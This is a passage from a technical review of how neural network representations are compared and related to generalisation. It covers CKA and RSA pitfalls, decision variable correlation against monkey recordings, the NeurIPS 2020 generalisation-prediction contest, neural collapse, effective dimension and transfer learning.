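*Dogs aren’t Cars*, a paper that grew out of two winning entries in a 2026 competition, argues that published comparisons have the same problem as the example with dogs and cars. According to the paper, CKA does not separate agreement about categories from agreement about individual images. When the images cover many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score, so CKA mostly measures whether both networks perform the task well.

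In one track of the competition from Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, entrants had to find the 1,000 images that made about 141 vision networks disagree most. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* argues for using images with similar meanings rather than strange or highly varied ones. It writes the networks' activities as X = M + W, where M contains the class means and W the deviations from them. The networks are all good ImageNet classifiers, so they largely agree on M when the classes are as different as dogs and furniture. If all the images belong to one class, M reduces to a single point, which centring removes, leaving only W.

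They therefore used only dogs and their wild relatives. They searched 6,250 such pictures for the 1,000 on which 25 stand-in networks disagreed most. On the competition's own networks, these images gave a mean CKA of 0.45, the lowest of any entry.

The result supports the argument, but the search for divisive pictures must account for some of the low score, and the report gives no score for 1,000 dogs drawn at random. *Dogs aren't Cars* also overstates its case in saying that using dog breeds removes the categorical signal "entirely". The pictures come from 118 breeds and seven wild species, and the networks learned to recognise each as a separate class. A beagle and a dalmatian therefore still differ in M if the classes are breeds. Removing that signal too would require many pictures of a single breed.

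In the other track, entrants picked the 20 most similar networks from the 141. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that an unrestricted search selected small convolutional networks. The team had expected vision transformers to win, because earlier work had found that networks of the same design resemble one another. The small networks had a mean CKA of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for the organisers' baseline. On the team's own test images, they scored 0.65 and an all-transformer set scored 0.39.

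The team's explanation is that small networks lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations, so they learn what every competent classifier must represent. This is a guess, since the team did not vary capacity while keeping the design fixed. A set of larger convolutional networks scored nearly as high, at 0.74, and the winning set itself includes VGG-11, which has about 133 million weights, roughly five times as many as ResNet-50. A rival entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.73 and attributes its score to similarity of design. The winning networks are alike in both respects, so the competition can't separate the two explanations.

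### Coarse agreement between pictures and text

Comparisons between vision models and language models have the same problem. Researchers give one model photographs and the other their captions, then check whether both models place the same items close together. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) replaced every caption with a similar one from another photograph. Human annotators judged most of the new captions wrong for their photographs, yet most of the measured agreement between the models remained. Two models can therefore score highly because both group beach scenes together, without matching a particular beach to its description.

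Some researchers hold that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow. The width problem affects the evidence for this claim too, because larger models tend to have wider layers. When Gröger and Wen corrected the scores for width and depth in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbours remained. They conclude that models converge on which items are close together but not on the overall arrangement. The caption experiment limits what can be inferred from this, because agreement about neighbours also survived most of the caption swaps.

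### Similar distances from different features

RSA can also show agreement between networks that represent different features. If one network represents only the shape of objects and another only their colour, both could be tested on images of apples, tomatoes, school buses and yellow lorries. Apples and tomatoes are similar in both shape and colour, and so are buses and lorries. The two RDMs will therefore match closely, although the networks have no feature in common.

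Dujmović and colleagues (2024) describe *second-order confounds* in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*. An ordinary confound is a feature that happens to occur with the category, such as grass behind cows. In a second-order confound, pairs of images that are more alike in one feature are also more alike in another. Their simulations produced high RSA scores between systems that classify objects in qualitatively different ways, and they argue that the image sets in past research probably contain such confounds.

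The researcher has to change the images so that shape and colour no longer vary together, because more images of the same kind will contain the same confound. In the example, the shape network would place a yellow apple with the apples, while the colour network would place it with the buses.

Two representations can score as highly similar without sharing a task variable. Cloos and colleagues (2024) adjusted artificial data until it matched recordings of brain activity according to a chosen measure. Scores for both CKA and linear predictivity could become high even though the data did not encode the variables the task required.

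The opposite error is to give a low score to two networks that represent the same features. Networks may store more features than they have units, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose one network gives each of four features its own unit, and another stores them in two units, each representing two features by opposite values. For four images that each contain a different feature, CKA is 0.82, although both networks distinguish the four features perfectly. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) study this effect in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* and argue for separating the features before comparing networks.

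### Which scores follow behaviour?

One way to choose between measures is to see which rate networks as similar when they behave similarly. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) did this for 19 vision models and 20 image collections. Some collections showed altered ImageNet objects, such as silhouettes, and others were for new tasks, such as recognising flowers.

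For each collection, they trained a linear readout on each network's activities, usually from the layer before the output. They compared the readouts' answers on held-out images for every pair of networks. Their behavioural measures included whether two networks confused the same classes and whether they made errors on the same images. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities with the representational similarities from each measure.

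Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, instead judged four measures by how well they separate families of networks. They used 35 vision models that differed in design and in whether they had learned from labels. They measured the separation with d′, which here is the difference between the mean scores for same-family and different-family pairs, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

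| Measure | Correlation with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of model families (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 3.03 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | not tested |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.02 |
| CCA | 0.22 | not tested |

Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains, does poorly on both criteria. It is so flexible that a trained network's activities can predict those of an untrained network well.

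The two criteria favour different measures, and there is a reason to prefer the behavioural one. In Bo and colleagues' experiments, most behavioural measures barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, so a measure that separates these families sharply may be detecting differences that hardly affect the networks' answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on the intuition that networks of one family ought to resemble each other.

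The correlations with behaviour are less impressive than they look, however, because some of the 19 networks had random weights. Trained and untrained networks behave very differently, so a measure could correlate well with behaviour just by separating these two groups, which Procrustes does best of all the measures. It would be more useful to predict differences between two good classifiers, but Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore such finer distinctions. "Behaviour" here also means the answers of a new linear readout, so the result might change if the layer were read another way.

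### Comparing decisions image by image

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoid the problem of category structure by comparing only the part of a representation that bears on a decision, one class at a time. For two networks and a pair of classes such as cars and boats, the method works as follows:

1. Reduce each network's activities to the 25 directions in which they vary most.
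2. In each network, find the line along which the two classes separate best.
3. Project every image onto that line. Its position is the *decision variable*, which shows how strongly the network's activity favours "car" over "boat".
4. Among the cars alone, correlate the two networks' decision variables. Do the same among the boats.
5. Repeat this for all pairs of classes and average the results.

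The correlation is high if the cars that score as most boat-like in one network also score as most boat-like in the other. It does not rise just because both networks separate cars from boats, since step 4 works within a class. The two networks in the example with four dogs and four cars have a CKA of 0.91 but a decision variable correlation of 0.

Noise would lower the correlation even between identical systems, so Qian and colleagues correct for it. They split each system's units at random into two halves and compute decision variables from each half. The correlation between halves of the same system shows how reliable the measurement is. If the halves of each system correlate at 0.6 and the two systems correlate at 0.3, the corrected value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

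The method was applied to recordings from 100 neurons per monkey in two visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, made while two macaques looked at 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. The monkeys correlated with each other at 0.57, but the average correlation between a monkey and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was only 0.29. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well (accuracy and match correlated at −0.70).

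Two popular remedies, adversarial training and larger training datasets, did not help. Adversarial training adds images with small changes designed to fool the network. Networks trained this way correlated strongly with one another (0.69), but their correlation with the monkeys was only 0.27. For networks trained on larger datasets, the correlation with the monkeys was 0.24.

Earlier studies compared answers directly, using *Cohen's kappa*, and reached different conclusions. This statistic measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would predict. It rises when observers share a bias. Suppose two classifiers answer "dog" to every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. Each is right half the time, and they are always right and wrong together, so kappa is 1, its maximum, even though neither has extracted anything from the pictures.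 Qian and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the earlier studies and found that its method of converting ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader categories had introduced a large shared bias. When they replaced that method with a different classifier, kappa largely agreed with their own results.

The evidence comes from two monkeys and a small sample of neurons. The monkeys only looked at the pictures, so the decision variables show what a linear classifier could decide from the recordings, not what the animals would have chosen. Many of the 43 networks are also closely related, which makes the correlation with accuracy less certain than the number of networks suggests.

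### The same function with different representations

All these comparisons assume that a network's representations reveal something about what it computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when this holds for a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has two layers of weights and no non-linear units, so its output for an input **x** is

**y** = W₂W₁**x**,

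and its hidden representation is W₁**x**. The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation and leaves every output the same.

In the eight-sound example, a network that reports position has output weights of 1 on the position unit and 0 on the loudness unit. Multiplying the loudness unit's activity by 0 makes the layer group sounds by position, and multiplying it by 100 makes the layer group them by loudness, but neither changes the network's answers. If the output weights are 0 and 1 instead, a network with the same representation reports loudness.

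Braun and colleagues divide all the weights that solve a task perfectly into four overlapping groups. *General linear solutions* need only give the best possible answers on the training data. *Least-squares solutions* must also have the smallest possible product W₂W₁, which makes them ignore input directions that never occurred in training. In both groups, the hidden layer can have almost any RDM. For example, they chose weights that arranged the items of a classification task in the shape of an elephant.

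In each of the other two groups, all solutions for the same training data have the same RDM. *Minimum representation-norm solutions* have the smallest total of squared hidden activities and squared output weights. *Minimum weight-norm solutions* have the smallest total of squared weights in both layers. In each group, the training data determine the representation except for rotations and reflections, which leave distances unchanged.

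RSA is therefore informative only for some networks. When Braun and colleagues varied the networks within each of the first two groups while keeping the function fixed, RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. Scores stayed constant within each of the last two groups, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

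### What pushes a network towards a task-specific representation?

In this model, how well a network generalises does not determine its hidden representation. The error on new data depends on the product W₂W₁, so two networks with the same product make identical errors on every input, whether or not it resembles the training data, even if their hidden layers differ. Input noise passes through the same product and increases the average error in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖². Robustness to input noise therefore favours least-squares solutions, but their hidden representations are still almost arbitrary.

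Unlike noise in the input, noise in the weights can affect two networks differently even when they compute the same function. Suppose a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has to copy its input. It can do this with input and output weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both weights, the average squared error for an input of 1 is 0.02 in the first network and 1.00 in the second, because the noise in the second network's small output weight is multiplied by a large hidden activity. Noise of the same size in the input produces an average squared error of 0.01 in both networks.

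Weight noise also makes irrelevant activity a source of error. In the example with the sounds, the output weight for loudness is 0. If noise changes it to 0.1, a loud sound that produces an activity of 10 shifts the answer by 1, a whole step along the series. A layer that doesn't encode loudness avoids this error. In general, the expected loss under weight noise grows with the squared hidden activities and squared output weights, which minimum representation-norm solutions minimise. To be robust to this noise, the network must therefore use a representation fixed by the task.

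Braun and colleagues' experiments with non-linear networks agreed with this, as far as they could test it. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and rearranged the hidden activities of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. They also expanded trained networks without changing their function, for instance by adding units that the output ignores. Without noise, the expanded networks made the same test errors as the originals. With noise in the weights, the networks with rescaled, added or duplicated units got worse faster, although averaging over the duplicates gave some protection.

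These results concern which solutions are possible, but ordinary training tends to produce solutions with small weights, either because of an explicit penalty or as a side effect of how training works. This may be why trained networks so often have representations that follow the task. Súkeník and colleagues' proof of neural collapse also relies on a penalty on the weights. Braun and colleagues call the preference for small weights an inductive bias that a researcher has to justify in each case.

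The generalisation result also applies only to networks that keep their original output weights. A new probe for loudness would work on the network that multiplies loudness by 100 but not on the one that multiplies it by 0.

### Claims that need more than a score

A similarity score well above that of unrelated layers of the same width shows that two networks arrange a particular set of images alike. The networks may still arrange other images differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives the example of two vision models that could be highly similar for pictures of raccoons but dissimilar for pictures of sunflowers.

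Researchers can show that two networks make the same mistakes only by comparing the networks' own outputs image by image. Decision variable correlation comes closer to this than CKA, but it uses its own classifier instead of the networks' outputs. To test whether the networks use the same features, researchers have to change one feature at a time and see whether both networks respond, as with the yellow apple.

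Showing that a network *uses* a given arrangement in a layer requires changing that layer's activity and observing the output, as Cacioli did for numerals. Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment* made this one of its two themes, focusing on when similarity between representations allows researchers to control what a system does.

Researchers who use a score to choose the best model of a brain should also check that the score can identify the right model. They can simulate data from each candidate model in turn and see whether the score picks the model that produced the data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* calls this the gold standard, but notes that researchers testing neural networks as models of the brain have mostly done it with simulated activity that lacks the noise of real recordings.

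## Predicting errors on new images of trained classes

Someone choosing between two networks will usually want to know how often each will be wrong on new images, but a similarity score only shows whether they arrange images alike. A network's *generalisation gap* is the difference between its accuracy on its training images and on new images of the same classes. A network that gets 100% of its training images and 88% of new ones right has a gap of 12 percentage points. Anyone with labelled test images can measure the gap, but predicting it from the network and its training images alone is much harder. Category structure is an obvious candidate for predicting the gap, since a layer that groups the training images tightly might do the same for new ones.

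### A contest to predict the gap

In 2020 a group of researchers, mostly at Google, turned this problem into a contest, with rules set out in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020). Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which had to be larger for networks with larger gaps.

Each of the eight tasks was a set of networks trained on the same images with different settings, such as depth, dropout and learning rate. Entrants could download two tasks for practice, two more determined the rankings during development, and four hidden tasks decided the winner. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) puts the total at 550 networks and six image collections. It also notes that ranking the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by test accuracy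 alone. This is because the organisers trained nearly all the networks until they made almost no errors on the training images. Even so, two networks of the same design could differ in accuracy by up to 20 points on new images.

If deeper networks both cluster their images more tightly and generalise better, a clustering measure could score well just by detecting depth. To control for such confounds, the organisers compared networks that shared some of their settings. For each pair in such a group, they noted which network had the higher value on the entrant's measure and which had the larger gap. They then computed the mutual information between these two rankings and repeated this for other combinations of settings. A score of 0 means that the measure gives no information about which network has the larger gap, and 100 means that it determines this for every pair.

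For a single group of networks, a score can be converted into the share of pairs ordered correctly. Ordering 80% of the pairs correctly leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, which gives a score of 100 × (1 − 0.72), or 28. A score of 44 corresponds to about 87% of pairs and a score of 9 to about 68%.

However, mutual information has no sign, so a measure that ordered 80% of the pairs *wrongly* would also score 28. So would one that was right in half the groups and consistently wrong in the others. A high score for a clustering measure therefore doesn't show that tighter clusters go with smaller gaps.

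### Tight clusters and mixed images

*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplied a measure of clustering by a measure of robustness.

The clustering measure was the *Davies–Bouldin index*. Let S_i be the typical distance of class i's representations from their centre, and M_ij the distance between the centres of classes i and j. For each class, the index takes the largest value of

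(S_i + S_j) / M_ij

over all other classes j, then averages these values over the classes. In the one-unit layer with class A at 0, 1 and 4 and class B at 6, 7 and 10, S is 1.70 for both classes and the centres are 6 apart, so the index is 3.40/6, or 0.57. If training moves the classes to 0, 0.5, 1 and 9, 9.5, 10, it falls to 0.09. Lower values mean tighter classes. Natekar and Sharma found that averaging over all the other classes usually worked better than taking the largest value.

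The robustness measure, *label-wise mixup*, is how often the network misclassifies an equal blend of two training images from the same class. A blend of two dogs should still be classified as a dog. Natekar and Sharma blended only within classes because a network that has never trained on blends will probably fail on a blend of a dog and a car, however well it generalises.

The table compares their winning entry with another of their measures, which estimates how far blended images lie from the network's decision boundary.

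| Task | Images | Clusters × mixup (winning entry) | Boundary distance of blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, practice | CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 2, practice | House numbers | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| 4, development | CINIC-10 | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| 5, development | CINIC-10, no batch normalisation | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| 6, hidden | Flowers | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| 7, hidden | Cats and dogs by breed | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| 8, hidden | Clothing | 9.2 | 1.5 |
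| 9, hidden | CIFAR-10, other networks | 25.9 | 20.8 |

(The organisers did not release a task 3.) On the four hidden tasks, the winning entry averaged 22.9 and the boundary measure 13.9. On the other four, the boundary measure did better, averaging 31.6 to the winning entry's 19.9. Most of the winning entry's lead on the hidden tasks came from the flowers task. Without it, the averages would be 15.9 and 14.7. Eight tasks are too few to show which kind of measure is better in general.

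It is also unclear how much the clustering contributed. Natekar and Sharma did not report hidden-task scores for the Davies–Bouldin index alone. On the house numbers, the index scored 8.0, mixup scored 22.8 and the product of the two scored 32.1, so including the index helped there. But the version they recommended for comparing networks of different designs used the first layer, which in Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's digit network was no more categorical after training than before. An index from that layer may reflect differences in simple features such as edges more than anything the network has learned about categories.

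The index did better when computed from the third-from-last layer, scoring 25.2 instead of 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 22.2 instead of 8.0 on the house numbers. That layer was chosen using knowledge of these two tasks, so the scores are probably inflated.

The contest's setup is dated. Its networks were small stacks of layers without a ResNet's shortcut connections, and its flower and pet photographs were only 32 pixels wide. After the organisers released the networks, some researchers tried to predict generalisation from robustness instead of clustering. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) examined how networks respond to disturbances, and *Input margins can predict generalization too* examined how far images lie from the decision boundary.

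### Tight training clusters, scattered test images

Natekar and Sharma avoided the layer just before the output because its representations might have converged on tight clusters regardless of the size of the generalisation gap. Hui and colleagues extended this concern into a general objection to explaining generalisation by neural collapse, because collapse is defined on the training images, while errors on new images depend on where the network represents those images.

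Suppose two networks place every training dog at 0 and every training cat at 10, with the decision boundary at 5. One network spreads new dogs between 0 and 3, and the other spreads them between 0 and 7. Any clustering score computed from the training images is the same for both networks, but only the second misclassifies some new dogs as cats.

Collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. A network trained on each image at most once cannot collapse, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that such networks can do as well on new images as networks trained until they make no errors on their training images. One can also construct a network that collapses on its training images but classifies all other images at random.

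In practice, test images did not collapse in any of the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks that Hui and colleagues trained across five image collections, including the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In some combinations, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, even the training images did not collapse completely.

The opposite effects of a larger training set on training and test clusters depend partly on when training stops. Each run ended once the loss was very low. With unlimited training, the researchers expect the training images to collapse completely whatever the training set's size, leaving only the trend for the test images. They also warn against reading much into that trend. Test images that scatter widely around their class centres will often land on the wrong side of a boundary, so tighter test clusters and fewer test errors are nearly the same observation.

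Some evidence does link collapse to better performance on new images. Papyan and colleagues saw accuracy on new images and robustness improve late in training, while collapse was taking place, as *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) points out. But this compares the same network at different points in training, and longer training changes more than the clusters. It can, for instance, push the decision boundary further from the training images. Comparisons between different networks give the link less support. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, trained ResNet18 networks with three optimisation methods and found that networks which collapse during training can still differ in test performance.

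So a clustering score computed on training images at the last layer is a poor way to predict the gap. Computing the score on held-out images avoids this objection, but it requires labels for those images, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

### Effective dimension and accuracy

Measures that don't need labels would be more useful. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) tested one on 52 published ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million weights and accuracies of 58% to 86%. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each network, computed the participation ratio of the last layer across all the images, and called this the output effective dimension.

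Networks with a higher effective dimension tended to be more accurate. The partial correlation, controlling for the number of weights, was 0.75 using representations of CIFAR-10 pictures, which none of the networks had trained on, and 0.67 using ImageNet pictures.

Yadav also found that more accurate networks reduce the dimension more between the first and last layers (a partial correlation of −0.71 on ImageNet pictures). Both this and the first result can hold if accurate networks start from a higher dimension. For example, a network that goes from a dimension of 100 to 20 compresses more than one that goes from 10 to 5, but still ends at a higher dimension.

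These correlations are with accuracy on new images, not with the generalisation gap. A network with 95% accuracy in training and 85% on new images would count as better than one with 76% and 75%, although its gap is ten times as large. The networks also differ in much more than their number of weights. The newer families came with better training methods, which Yadav did not control for, so the effective dimension may partly reflect how recent a network is.

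### Why lower dimension can also be better

Ansuini and colleagues had found the opposite correlation in 2019, with a lower *intrinsic* dimension in the last layer going with better accuracy on new images. The two findings are compatible because the measures respond differently to clusters. In a completely collapsed network with 1,000 classes, the class centres spread equally in 999 directions, so the participation ratio is 999. But each class is a single point, so an estimator that uses only close neighbours gives a dimension close to zero. As classes become tighter and their centres spread out, the participation ratio can rise while the intrinsic dimension falls.

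The sets of networks also differ. Yadav's includes vision transformers and ConvNeXt, which did not exist in 2019. A relationship that holds across many network families can be absent or reversed within one, so even the same measure might have given different results on the two sets.

The number of classes may explain a further reversal within Yadav's study. In language networks he trained to classify sentences, *lower* effective dimension went with better accuracy, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.94. A fully collapsed network with C equally common classes has a participation ratio of C − 1, which is listed in the table beside his measurements.

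| Task | Classes | Ratio under full collapse | Most accurate network | Least accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentence | 2 | 1 | 1.27 (95% correct) | 4.43 (83%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 2 | 1.89 (82%) | 5.21 (65%) |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 10 | 9 | 4.2 (95%) | 1.9 (84%) |

In each row, the most accurate network is closer to the collapsed value. With two classes, a lower ratio is better because any excess over 1 is variation that isn't needed to separate the classes. A higher ratio is better with 1,000 classes, probably because a low one means that many class centres lie along only a few directions. If this is right, the effective dimension mostly reflects how well the class centres are separated, rather than a general "richness" of the representation, as Yadav suggests.

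Yadav did not test this explanation, and one of his results doesn't fit it. A ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 4.1, while another, trained for a different experiment, had an effective dimension of 9.8 and 87% accuracy. Computing the ratio separately for the class centres and for the variation around them would show what the total reflects.

### Changing the dimension

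To test whether effective dimension causally affects accuracy, Yadav also added noise to the activity just before the output in three networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the ResNet18, the strongest noise raised the effective dimension from 9.8 to 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In a DenseNet121, it lowered accuracy by 76 points. Across all three networks and all noise levels, the change in dimension correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.94, though this correlation is driven mostly by the DenseNet121. Three other kinds of noise gave similar correlations in the ResNet18.

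The experiment can't show that the relationship is causal, although he concludes that it is. Noise raises the dimension because it adds variation in every direction, and it lowers accuracy because it pushes some images across a boundary. Both are effects of the noise, so one need not cause the other. The relationship is also the opposite of the one he found across the 52 classifiers, where a higher dimension went with better accuracy. Adding units that the output layer ignores, as Braun and colleagues did, would be a better test because it can change the dimension without changing any answers.

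His other intervention removed directions instead of adding variation, keeping only those in which the activity varied most. The ResNet18 stayed within 0.2 points of its original accuracy with nine of 512 directions, but lost about three points with eight. The ResNet34 and the DenseNet121 showed the same drop between nine and eight. The result shows only that the networks weren't using the discarded directions, though Yadav presents it as an improvement in geometry that maintains accuracy. The drop below nine is more interesting, because ten equally spaced class centres need exactly nine directions.

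His results for 15 language models that generate text are weaker still. He reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality", but he measures quality by the output effective dimension, which is also part of the formula for compression. He didn't measure how well these models classified anything.

### Noise training and the trained categories

The discussion so far concerns new images taken in the same way as the training images. When images are noisy or blurred, ordinary test accuracy is usually the best predictor of a network's accuracy, but it can't show how training on some noisy categories affects accuracy on the others. Jang and Tong (2025) tested this effect in people and in networks in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*.

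They mixed each grey-scale photograph with random pixel noise in the proportion

w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise,

so w = 0.3 means 30% photograph. The *threshold* is the value of w at which an observer reaches a fixed level of accuracy. A lower threshold means greater robustness. There were eight categories of animals, such as bears and owls, and eight of objects, such as teapots and jeeps. Jang and Tong always measured thresholds on photographs that had not appeared in training.

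In a first experiment, 20 people practised on 800 noisy photographs from all 16 categories, and their thresholds fell. Six convolutional networks, previously trained only on clear ImageNet photographs, were at first much less robust than the people. After training on the same 800 photographs, the networks were about as robust as the people.

In a second experiment, 32 other people trained on either animals or objects, and the benefit did not detectably carry over to the untrained category. All 16 people who trained on animals got better at recognising noisy animals, but the group did not improve on objects. Of the 16 who trained on objects, 13 improved on objects, but the group did not improve on animals. The evidence for a difference between trained and untrained categories is strong for the animal group (p = 0.0001) but weak for the object group (p = 0.099), so some transfer from objects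 to animals remains possible.

The networks improved a lot on the trained categories and, unlike people, moderately on the others. Jang and Tong suspected that people had already learned whatever carries over between categories, from years of looking through rain, snow and dust. To test this, they first trained the networks with mild noise in all 16 categories, until the networks were about as robust as people were before training. Training with strong noise in half the categories then helped only with that half, as it had in people. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that human robustness comes from experience with weather.

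Jang and Tong also located the two effects in the 19-layer network VGG19. For each layer, they measured how much noise could be added to a photograph before the layer's activity no longer resembled its activity for the clear version. The gain for all categories built up over layers 1 to 4 and persisted through the middle of the network. From about layer 13, the trained categories continued to gain while the untrained ones lost much of the benefit. Most of the gain carried over when only layers 1 to 4 were allowed to learn, but hardly any did when only layers 13 to 19 were.

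This is the most direct link in these experiments between category structure and errors on altered images. Robustness learned in the late layers applies mainly to the categories that provided the noisy examples, and late layers are also the most categorical in the VGG16 that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured. Jang and Tong did not measure clustering, however, so it remains open whether robustness learned in more categorical layers transfers less to other categories. A score averaged over all categories would not show the effect, because the same network can be robust for owls and fragile for teapots.

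Training on some categories gives a narrower benefit than training on others. In an exploratory test, Jang and Tong trained networks on strong noise in only four of the eight animal or object categories. In three of the four groupings, only the trained categories improved, but training on bison, hamsters, lions and owls also helped with bears, elephants, cats and hares. Networks trained on this noise also did better on other kinds of pixel noise and on some compressed images, but hardly better on blurred ones.

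### Do people generalise at once?

People and networks may also differ in how the gap develops as they learn. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, taught both to sort unfamiliar three-dimensional shapes into three categories. Software that imitates embryo growth and the branching of species generated the shapes, so members of a category resembled one another like relatives, but no simple rule defined the category.

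Each learner went through the same 36 training images six times, with feedback after every answer. After each round, the learner took a test on 51 new images without feedback. Twelve people took part, but the analysis covers only seven because one was above chance from the start and four others showed no clear learning. Huber and colleagues used six networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained each one 20 times.

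They define the *generalisation lag* as training accuracy minus test accuracy, averaged over the rounds in which a learner's training accuracy was above chance and its test accuracy had not begun to fall.

| Learner | Generalisation lag |
|---|---|
| People | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.048 |
| VGG-16 | 0.107 |
| AlexNet | 0.122 |
| Vision transformer | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 |
| EfficientNet | 0.256 |

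Huber and colleagues conclude that people form representations that generalise immediately, while networks first learn details of the training images and only later learn something that carries over to new images. Neither a network's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how long this delay lasted.

The networks have a larger lag than people because they did better on the *training* images, where the three older networks reached 92% and the three newer ones 96%, compared with 79% for people. The lag doesn't mean that they were late to recognise new images. Accuracy on new images rose at a similar rate in people and networks. People reached 75%, while the older networks averaged 75% at their best and the newer ones 83%. A learner who can't remember 36 odd shapes individually will have a small lag even without an especially good grasp of the categories.

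People's lag averaged only 0.002, but it varied between rounds. In the last round, they were almost four points better on the training images than on the test images, so they must have done slightly better on the test images in some earlier rounds. This is plausible because each test came after a full round of feedback, whereas the training score included answers from the start of the round.

The study measured only answers, so its conclusion about representations is an inference. An earlier version, *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, was more cautious and put "evidence for representational divergence?" in its subtitle. Researchers could answer that question for the networks by computing a clustering index after each round, separately for training and test images. If the networks learn in two stages, training images should cluster several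 rounds before test images do. If both cluster at the same time, the lag would come from memorising individual images on top of categories that already generalise.

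## Predicting performance on classes absent from training

Researchers usually fit a linear probe to a network's frozen representations to recognise classes that the network never saw in training. This form of *transfer learning* needs much less data than training a whole network. Tight clustering of the trained classes could help the probe if the network has learned to group images in general, or harm it if the network has discarded information that wasn't needed to distinguish those classes. Published evidence supports both possibilities.

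### The case for collapse

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps. They measure how tight two classes are with the *class-distance normalised variance*,

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2|**μ**₁ − **μ**₂|²),

where Var is the average squared distance of a class's representations from their mean, **μ**. In the one-unit layer with class A at 0, 1 and 4 and class B at 6, 7 and 10, both variances are 2.89 and the means are 6 apart, so V is 0.08. If training moves the classes to 0, 0.5, 1 and 9, 9.5, 10, V falls to 0.002.

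Their theory treats classes as statisticians usually treat examples, assuming that the training classes and the new classes are random draws from one large pool. A network that clusters many randomly drawn classes should then cluster most others from the pool too. The theory gives an upper limit on how far the average V for new classes can exceed the average for trained ones. This limit shrinks roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes, so using four times as many classes roughly halves it.

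If V is small for the new classes, a few labelled examples are enough to tell them apart. Suppose a classifier estimates the mean of each of k classes from n examples and assigns every image to the nearest mean. Its expected error is at most

16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n).

With five classes and five examples of each, the limit is 76.8 times V. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so the guarantee is useful only if V is below about 0.01. Galanti and colleagues derive much stronger guarantees for classes with a Gaussian distribution. A follow-up, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), also considers a weaker condition than collapse, which requires only that the nearest class centre usually gives the right answer.

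Generalising from trained to new classes depends on a strong assumption. The limit on V contains the smallest distance between any two class means in the pool, so it is useful only if the network already keeps all the new classes apart. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. A network that places beagles and dalmatians at the same point because it learned to call both "dog" would violate the assumption, and critics of collapse worry about this failure.

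The experiments used networks trained on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes from each of four image collections. A linear classifier was then fitted to tasks with five new classes. As the number of training classes rose, V fell on the new classes and accuracy improved, as the theory predicts. But V rose on the trained classes, because a larger set of classes is harder to separate. Networks with looser clusters on the trained classes therefore tended to have tighter clusters on the new ones. V remained much higher for new classes than for trained ones, except in a collection of handwritten characters.

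Their method also gives a reason not to train for as long as possible. Their best version on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, used a network from the first 60 passes through the data, partly to avoid overfitting to the training classes. It classified 74.7% of images correctly with five examples per class.

### Better losses, worse transfer

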